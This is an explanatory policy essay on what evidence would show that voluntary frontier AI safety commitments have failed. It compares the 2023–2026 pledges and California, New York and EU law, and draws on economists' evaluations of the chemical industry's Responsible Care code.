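# What evidence should establish that voluntary frontier AI safety commitments have failed

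## What have frontier AI companies promised?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and few companies can afford to build them. The best known are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) in the United States. France has Mistral AI, and China has several developers. Governments fear that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or that its developers could lose control of it. Since 2023, governments have responded largely by asking the companies for promises.

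A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that the law does not require a company to make or keep. Self-regulation is broader and covers all the rules that companies set and enforce for themselves, alone or through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Any argument about whether self-regulation has failed has to start with what companies have promised to do and whether an outsider could tell if they broke those promises.

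### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced safety commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The aim, according to the Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023), was to ensure that AI products were safe before release. Eight more companies joined that September, Nvidia and IBM among them, and Apple followed in 2024. All of them made the same eight promises:

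1. to have staff and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
2. to share information about risks with governments and with one another;
3. to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against thieves and insiders;
4. to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. to give users a way to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
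6. to report publicly what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them;
7. to give priority to research on the risks to society;
8. to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

Some of these promises are easy to check, such as publishing a report on a new model's abilities and limits. Others are barely testable, since nobody can say how much research on social risk is enough. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market. The companies accepted no outside checker and no penalty. They agreed that the commitments would stand until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, so by its own terms the arrangement was a temporary step toward law. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* makes the same point about soft law in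 general, meaning rules without legal force, and warns against letting it become a permanent substitute.

On 21 May 2024, sixteen organisations signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Ten were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's update log for the document.

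The Seoul signatories reaffirmed all eight White House items as current best practice. They also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Each company would name the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how its safeguards would keep a model below them, and set out what it would do if they could not. The strongest promise any of these companies has made to a government is the commitment, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

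That promise has a condition and a consequence, so an outsider could in principle catch a company breaking it. But the company chooses the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may change its approach as the science develops, provided it explains the change publicly. It may also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. The signatories promised to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models. No institution verifies that companies keep these commitments, and the text sets no penalty for breaking them.

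### The companies' own frameworks

Three companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs around the February 2025 deadline.

Most of these documents make if-then commitments. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going on. Under OpenAI's original version, staff would score each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's capacity to act on its own. They would then score it again with safeguards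 applied. OpenAI would release a model only if this second score was medium or below, and continue developing it only if the score was high or below. Anthropic's first policy included a promise to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

Mostly, a company's own employees run the tests, interpret the results and decide what to do next, though some companies also bring in outside testers and give their boards a role. Each company can change its framework at any time, and several have done so.

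### The pledges of 2026

Under Donald Trump, the US government kept to the voluntary approach. A June 2026 order invited developers to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

On 29 September 2026, after a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents, Trump and six company leaders signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not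 sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

Trump posted the text on his website, Truth Social. The main clauses also appear in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, and the opening ones in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Each company promises four layers of control:

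- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and that keep them from hacking into systems;
- an internal team to make sure those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them.

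This resembles how a listed company checks its accounts, and it fills a gap in the Seoul commitments by giving outsiders a defined job. That job is narrow, because the auditor asks whether the controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what they are intended to do. The four layers set no limit on acceptable risk and include no promise to stop. Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised them before.

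The September text had no dates, but the White House supplied them on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the audit itself.

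Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no enforcement mechanism behind the phrase. The official monitor is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first act was to tell companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and fix it at once, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The meeting opened a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how government should handle the technology. The accord allows for legislation in time, stating that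 "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

A different group of signatories met in Paris on 9 November 2026. The nine governments that signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The US and Chinese governments did not sign.

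The declaration's wording is firmer on some points than on others. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. They only "acknowledge" the danger that people will remove safeguards from models with public weights, and they support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which means little in a country whose authorities have set none. The declaration contains no deadlines or penalties.

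The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. King Charles III had invited developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted ten principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. They promise AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that stays under human control. LaCasse mentions no deadline and nobody to check compliance, and says it is unclear how binding the principles are. These are the hardest of all the promises to test, because almost any conduct short of scandal would fit them.

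Of these companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have signed every collective pledge from 2023 to Dumfries House. Google did not sign the Paris Declaration, and Microsoft did not sign the Joint Commitment.

### What the law now backs

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety. In September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with Trump opposed to legislation. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) want Congress to act rather than leave the matter to the states. For now, the binding rules come from California and the European Union, with New York soon to follow.

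California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

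California law requires a company to follow its own safety framework, but does not set how safe a model must be. A promise is therefore enforceable for as long as it remains in the framework. A company can drop a promise, but it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating a text close to California's. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The negotiated version dropped a ban, in the bill the legislature first passed, on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

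The EU AI Act goes further. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must evaluate and secure them, reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

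The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. Signing is optional, but a company that declines must show the European Commission that it meets the Act's requirements some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed in 2025; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

| Promise | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
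|---|---|---|
| Have a safety framework | Must publish it | Code signatories must write one and send it to the Commission |
| Follow the framework | Required | Required of Code signatories |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Required; the Code's limits run from 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Use outside evaluators | Must disclose how far it does so | Code signatories must, with exceptions |
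| Hold back a model that is too risky | Only if the company's framework contains that promise | Code signatories must, by criteria they set themselves |

The bottom row matters most for the Seoul promise. In Europe, a similar promise now has legal weight, though the company still sets the limit. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, sees this as a general drift in which providers rather than regulators set the standards for judging their own systems. In the United States, the promise binds a company only as long as it chooses to keep the promise in its framework.

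Much of the rest is still voluntary. No US law requires a company to hire the external auditor or set up the board committee described in the Joint Commitment, or to let federal agencies examine a model before release. The Paris promise of shutdown mechanisms, the White House promises on social research and the Dumfries House Principles carry no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission might in theory pursue a company that broke a public promise about safety, because American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers. But Duball observed that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

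## What would it mean for these promises to fail?

People who say that AI self-regulation has failed rarely say how, though the right remedy depends on the kind of failure. If an important company never signed, fining the companies that did will not help and may discourage others from signing. Recruiting more signatories will not help when an existing signatory has broken its word.

These promises can fail in five distinct ways. Coverage failure means that companies that matter never join the commitment, or leave it. Compliance failure means that a company does not do what it promised. Dilution means that a company rewrites its promise to require less. Ineffectiveness means that a company keeps its promise but would have acted the same way without it. Insufficiency means that companies keep their promises and reduce the risk, but the remaining risk is too high.

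| Failure | What an observer would see | What would count against it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A developer of comparable models has not signed, or has withdrawn | The absent companies are far behind, or respect the same limits without signing | Rules that bind every developer |
| Compliance | A signatory acts against the text | Outside checks confirm that it did what it promised | Checks, and penalties for the company at fault |
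| Dilution | A new version requires less than the old one | The new version protects the public at least as well | Notice of changes, and a minimum that companies cannot rewrite |
| Ineffectiveness | Signatories act as they would have acted anyway | The promise made a company do something costly that it had not planned | Stricter content, in a new promise or a law |
| Insufficiency | Independent assessors find too much risk even where companies comply | They find the risk within a level that the public accepts | Limits set by a public authority |

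One failure can cause another. Fauchet (2026) argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them", because a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind them. If that is right, a gap in coverage will in time push signatories to break or rewrite their promises.

### The Seoul promise as a test case

At Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. This promise could fail in all five ways.

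The number of signatories is a poor measure of coverage, because a developer of weak models adds little by signing, while one absent company with a leading model could create the danger that the others have agreed to avoid. Coverage also varies between arrangements. When an article in Lawfare examined the Frontier Model Forum, xAI was the only major developer that did not belong, but xAI did sign the commitments at Seoul. The article proposes an industry body with compulsory membership and government supervision. Even such a body would not cover developers in other countries, which is why Fauchet wants a global agreement.

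The clearest breach of the Seoul promise would be a company releasing a model after its own tests put the risk above the threshold even with safeguards. The signatories accepted that outsiders might want to check. A footnote to the text, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." But the promise also covers development, and outsiders seldom see a model at that stage, so a lack of reported breaches is weak evidence of compliance. Companies may also not yet have had to stop, because the promise to do so applies only when a model's risk crosses the threshold and no safeguard can bring it back down. Until that happens, a company has neither kept nor broken that promise.

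Promises about routine conduct are easier to check. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute, a body outside the companies, knew whether it had received the promised access. However, a delay is weaker evidence of failure than a refusal, and a company that is late can deny breaking a promise that has no deadline.

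A company can avoid breaking the Seoul promise by raising its threshold as its models approach it. Comparing the dated versions of each framework can reveal this dilution. A company may have good reason to raise a threshold if new research shows that the old one measured the wrong thing, but the change looks much more like dilution if it comes just before a release that the old version would have blocked. Penalties for breach don't help here, because the company hasn't broken its promise. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan* criticizes the plan for having no answer for when "the next safety commitment quietly disappears".

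### Why a kept promise can achieve nothing

Additionality is the difference a commitment makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a company holds back two dangerous models in a year, as it promised to. The promise prevented two releases if the company would otherwise have released both models, but none if it would have held them back anyway for fear of lawsuits or a staff revolt. The company's compliance record is perfect in either case, so an observer has to estimate what it would have done without the promise.

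The Seoul commitments show how hard that is. The UK government announced that companies would publish safety frameworks "where they have not done so already". Three companies already had, so that part of the deal required little new from them. For others, the timing suggests a real effect. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris summit in February 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford lists frameworks that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the UAE's G42 released around the deadline. It is hard to believe that all five would have published then without a summit. But some might have published later anyway, and publishing a framework does not by itself change what a company does. The promise to stop has additionality only if it changes what a company builds or releases, which it cannot do if the threshold is so high that no model ever reaches it.

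The best evidence of an effect would be an internal record showing that a company wanted to release a model, found that it exceeded the threshold, and held it back to its own disadvantage. Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign is less reliable, because careful companies may be more likely to sign, which would make the promise look more effective than it is.

The comparison can also understate a promise's effect. Wildeford draws on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung about tort law, under which people sue over harm. When courts decide whether a company took reasonable care, they often look at what similar companies do. A practice that spreads through voluntary commitments could become a standard that courts apply to companies that never signed. Those companies might then behave more carefully too, and the promise's success would shrink the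 difference between the two groups.

Additionality can change over time. A promise that required nothing new of a company in 2024 may restrain it in 2026, when competition is fiercer and the temptation to cut corners is greater. Additionality can also be negative. One reader of Wildeford's essay commented that voluntary commitments might lull people into a false sense of safety, which would make the commitments worse than useless.

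### When every company keeps its word

Each company chose its own threshold, so the risk could still be too high even if every developer signs, nobody breaks or weakens the promise, and the promise stops some releases. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* calls the level of the thresholds and the strength of the safeguards "absolutely crucial", but hard to evaluate or to write into a commitment. It also calls it regrettable that the text doesn't cover internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models, for instance to develop further AI.

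Risks also add up across companies. Each company compares its own models with its own threshold, but the public bears the combined risk. Hypothetically, if ten companies each accepted a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and those chances were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10%. Compliance audits would not reveal this total risk, so somebody has to estimate it, and a public authority has to decide how much is acceptable.

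Much of the disagreement over self-regulation comes from people judging different things. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the White House commitments, and the companies' work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among the existing "building blocks" of a safety regime. This is a point about how many companies take part. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, says in its *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI* that the evidence makes it "quite clear" that "self-regulatory approaches don’t work". She is judging outcomes, referring to a decade of crises caused by technology companies. Both could be right, since outcomes can be bad even when many companies take part. Neither participation nor outcomes show whether a particular company kept a particular promise.

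### The case that promises are inadequate by design

Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Barack Obama, objects to companies having power over their own rules, however they have used it so far. "Power does not regulate itself", he writes in *The empty national AI policy framework*. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he complains that September's Joint Commitment lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body at the G7 summit in June, Wheeler welcomed the idea in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), provided that governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. Without enforcement, he argues, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

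Ten years of perfect compliance would not answer Wheeler, since the companies could still stop whenever they liked, but evidence about enforcement might. His models are the Financial Action Task Force, whose standards against money laundering carry the threat of blacklisting, and Basel III, a set of capital rules that national regulators impose on banks. His argument assumes that such standards work because they are enforced. Evidence that unenforced standards achieve as much, or that enforced ones achieve little, would count against it. The blacklisting example also suggests that he would accept penalties other than statutory fines. If major customers reliably refused to deal with any developer that failed its audit, that would come close to the pressure he describes, though he would still want government oversight.

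The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, relies more on predictions about behaviour. Its *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, published after the Seoul summit, accepts that safety frameworks are useful as one layer of protection among several, but argues that companies can violate them "without serious repercussions" and that the pursuit of profit can erode safety practices. Evidence can test both claims. A reader replied beneath the newsletter that breaking a promise has real consequences, because the company looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own staff and may face claims for deceptive advertising or misleading shareholders. The reader added that established procedures are hard to dismantle in a large bureaucracy. Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* adds that the testing and reporting promised in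 2023 would produce documents that the Federal Trade Commission could use as evidence.

So far these costs are mostly potential. If a court made a company pay heavily for breaking a safety promise, or if several companies gave up large revenues to keep such a promise, the Center would have to revise its account of the incentives. It could still argue that voluntary promises are insufficient, as it does in its headline, and demand binding law.

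### The case for a voluntary standard

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favours industry-led standards largely because he distrusts government control over AI releases. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) he calls pre-approval, like that required for new drugs in the US, "an undesirable approach for governing fast-moving AI". He expects that an agency with power over releases would be influenced by the companies it regulates, punish those out of political favour and create legal uncertainty. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) describes September's accord as "in many ways a positive step" toward a self-regulation standard, but notes that it leaves questions open.

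Londoño objects to some arrangements that are labeled "voluntary". After Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models in the summer of 2026, the White House invoked export controls to keep foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic shut the models down for weeks. Londoño concluded that companies refusing the government's supposedly optional tests would probably face retaliation, and called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". He wants Congress to pass a statute that limits what officials can do and leaves room for industry-led development. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* makes a related distinction between voluntary review and industry self-regulation. Because of this distinction, the breakdown of a government testing scheme does not show that the companies' own promises have failed.

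*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026) comes closest to offering a test of failure. Londoño argues that evaluation exists to give the public "a second voice" on whether a company's safety claims are sound, so people need to know who the evaluators are, what criteria they use and what they find. He calls a framework that raises more questions than it answers "worse than no framework at all". By that standard, the Joint Commitment would fail if its auditors used secret criteria and published nothing, even if every company passed.

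That finding would probably lead Londoño to ask for a more open scheme. He names no number of breaches or amount of harm that would make him accept licensing. He objects to what governments do with such power, so evidence about governments seems more likely to persuade him, such as an agency's record of approving models quickly, on technical grounds and without favouritism.

Kevin Frazier, also writing for Cato, is more definite about when private rules have failed. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026) recounts how a 1934 law left American stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said that the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Gaps emerged between what the exchanges did and what the market needed, and in 1975 Congress gave the commission far more power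 over them. Frazier accepts that some of this was justified. For AI he proposes several private evaluation bodies, each under a federal agency that would intervene when one "repeatedly fails to detect significant risks". An agency could check that condition, but the stock exchange precedent is less encouraging because 41 years passed between the two laws.

### The case that promises are a first step

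Wildeford sees voluntary commitments as "a crucial stage in a well-established process". Companies write their own policies, governments gather these into shared commitments, and the practices that work spread through the industry. Legislators can then make them compulsory if best practice "isn’t widely followed or is deemed insufficient". Aviation safety in the United States developed this way. This process lets lawmakers see a rule working before they impose it. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act as a warning, because full environmental reviews under it sometimes take more than four or five years and have held up clean energy projects. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, expressed a similar view of voluntary commitments in September 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* presents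 his view that they are "a start" and that real safety will take enforceable standards and independent oversight.

This position is hard to refute, because it treats kept promises as evidence that the first stage is working and broken ones as a reason to move to the second. Evidence against it would be a first stage that never ends, or legislators using the promises as an excuse to do nothing. The results so far are mixed, since California and the EU have given safety frameworks legal force and Congress has not. Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* warned that American legislation to replace the 2023 White House commitments "may be a long time coming", and more than three years later Congress has not passed any. California's legislation came after the promises, but this does not prove that they helped, since legislators might have acted sooner without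 them.

Wildeford doubts that AI will allow the decades aviation had to turn custom into law. The collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to learn from it. He concludes that governments may have to step in earlier than they normally would and accept the risk of regulating badly. He does not say when they should step in, or who should decide that best practice has become insufficient.

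## How was self-regulation judged in the chemical industry?

Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code that American chemical companies adopted in 1989, is one of the few voluntary programmes whose effects economists have measured on a large scale. They compared thousands of plants, some covered by the code and some not, to estimate how much difference it made.

### The code that followed Bhopal

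In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). People who did not live near a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that this shared reputation gives companies a common reason to regulate themselves, but also tempts each one to leave the effort to others.

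The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made the Responsible Care code a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the code. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop called Responsible Care probably the world's leading voluntary environmental programme for a single industry.

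The American version had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, the handling of products after sale, and emergency planning with neighbours. They specified what companies had to organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. AI safety frameworks give companies similar discretion.

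At first, nobody outside a company had to check whether it followed the codes. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. It relied instead on offers of help and on embarrassment at meetings of chief executives, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of expulsions was partly due to antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors may punish one another.

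### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Between 1987 and 1996 American chemical plants cut their toxic emissions by nearly half, after weighting each chemical by how poisonous it is. The industry could have presented that fall as the code's achievement, but plants outside the code were cutting emissions too. To judge the code, King and Lenox needed to know how far its members' emissions would have fallen without it. Nobody can observe that, so they used non-members as a stand-in. Their method had four steps:

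1. Measure the same outcome at every plant. Since 1987 US law has made factories above a certain size report their toxic emissions to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox drew on it for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They counted one pound of arsenic as heavily as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. Adjust for size and product. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its line of business, then subtracted the prediction from the actual figure. A positive result meant that the plant was dirtier than its peers.
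3. Compare members' progress with that of non-members, allowing for other measured differences between them.
4. Check whether members differed in some further way that could explain the gap without the code.

The third step estimates a simple equation:

improvement = δ × membership + effects of other measured traits + error

Membership is 1 for a company in the code and 0 for a company outside it, so δ is the estimated effect of belonging. If members cut their emissions by 20% while otherwise similar non-members cut theirs by 25%, δ is negative even though members cut their emissions. That would suggest that the code achieved nothing or even slowed its members down.

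King and Lenox did get a negative δ. Relative to their peers, members improved more slowly than non-members.

The fourth step matters because companies chose whether to join. King and Lenox found that members were larger and better known than other chemical firms. Members also polluted more, both compared with firms in the same lines of business and because they worked in dirtier ones. A company under attack for pollution has the most to gain from a public sign of good conduct. Simply comparing members with other firms could therefore make the code appear to increase pollution when members were dirtier to begin with. The comparison could also make the code look more effective than it was, because dirty plants may have cheap improvements still to make.

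To deal with this, King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, which cancels out permanent differences between companies. The harmful effect was then no longer statistically significant. But the test had little data, because only firms that joined or left could contribute to it, and membership grew only from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the code had made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster than other companies.

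King and Lenox also found that non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept improving at their old pace. They suggest that the code may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it. If so, the non-members' record doesn't show what would have happened without the code, and members compare badly partly because the code led non-members to improve.

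### Opposite verdicts on pollution and accidents

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. To address self-selection into the program, they used instrumental variables, which affect whether a plant's owner joins but affect the plant's pollution only through that decision.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, gives an example. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the code now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. If the Louisiana plant's pollution then changes relative to similar plants, the code is a more likely cause than anything that already set the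 plant apart.

The draft also shows how much selection can distort the result. Before the correction for selection, member plants polluted about 20% more per employee than comparable non-members. After it, the gap was 3% to 5%, too small to distinguish from zero. The published paper, which covers more plants, reports a larger effect: membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of decline. The large change between versions is a reason to distrust the exact figure, but neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average. The draft suggests that some companies used membership as a substitute for cleaning up.

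The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached the opposite conclusion on safety. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital, and found 304 at 2,963 plants over the same years. The unadjusted accident rate was higher at member plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 elsewhere. After correcting for selection, however, membership in the code appeared to prevent 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a fall of 69%.

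The instrument for joining the code was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that federal air pollution law already required it to control. A firm with a high share had to clean up anyway, so it could join for the publicity and meet the code's pollution duties at little extra cost. The share should not affect accidents directly, because equipment that removes toxins from exhaust air does not stop workers from falling or tanks from bursting.

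The estimated 69% reduction in accidents is less certain than it sounds. It is significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard, and the effect on fatal accidents was not statistically significant. The estimate also implies that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the code, almost four times the actual rate at non-member plants, which would make them exceptionally dangerous. A second method, which matched member plants with non-members that had similar odds of joining, also found a reduction, but a much smaller one of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

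Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the different results for pollution and accidents to companies' incentives. Preventing accidents mostly takes managers' attention, and it saves a company money on insurance and legal claims. Cutting pollution often means rebuilding a production process, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals on the register, so a company gained little by emitting less of them. On this account, the code worked where it drew companies' attention to their own interests but not where it required a sacrifice, as promises to hold back a profitable AI model do.

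Whether Responsible Care was judged a success would have depended on the test chosen in 1989, since it would have failed on pollution but could have passed on accidents. Companies had promised under the code to improve on both. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident did less harm to other companies after the industry created the code. This was a success by the industry's own standard, because it had set out to repair its reputation, but it is not evidence that people living near chemical plants were safer.

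### Outside certification

The industry responded to its critics. When Lenox presented new research in 2002, an industry representative replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member had to obtain third-party certification. King, quoted in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says the features of an effective programme include impartial evaluation and either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

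If a lack of checking had been the main weakness, results should have improved after 2005. Two studies looked for that improvement by comparing changes at member and non-member plants over the same period. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no detectable average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

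Outside checks may still help despite these results, since a modest effect on something as rare as a serious accident is easy to miss. It may also matter that the certifiers examined management systems, because a plant can have an excellent one and still emit a great deal. The audits promised in the AI companies' Joint Commitment carry the same risk.

### Plant security after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 raised the fear that terrorists would blow up a chemical plant near a city. In June 2002 the American Chemistry Council adopted a Security Code that required its members to assess their weak points, draw up security plans and let a third party verify the improvements. The council estimated that its members spent $2 billion on security in the 15 months after the attacks and another $1.1 billion in 2004.

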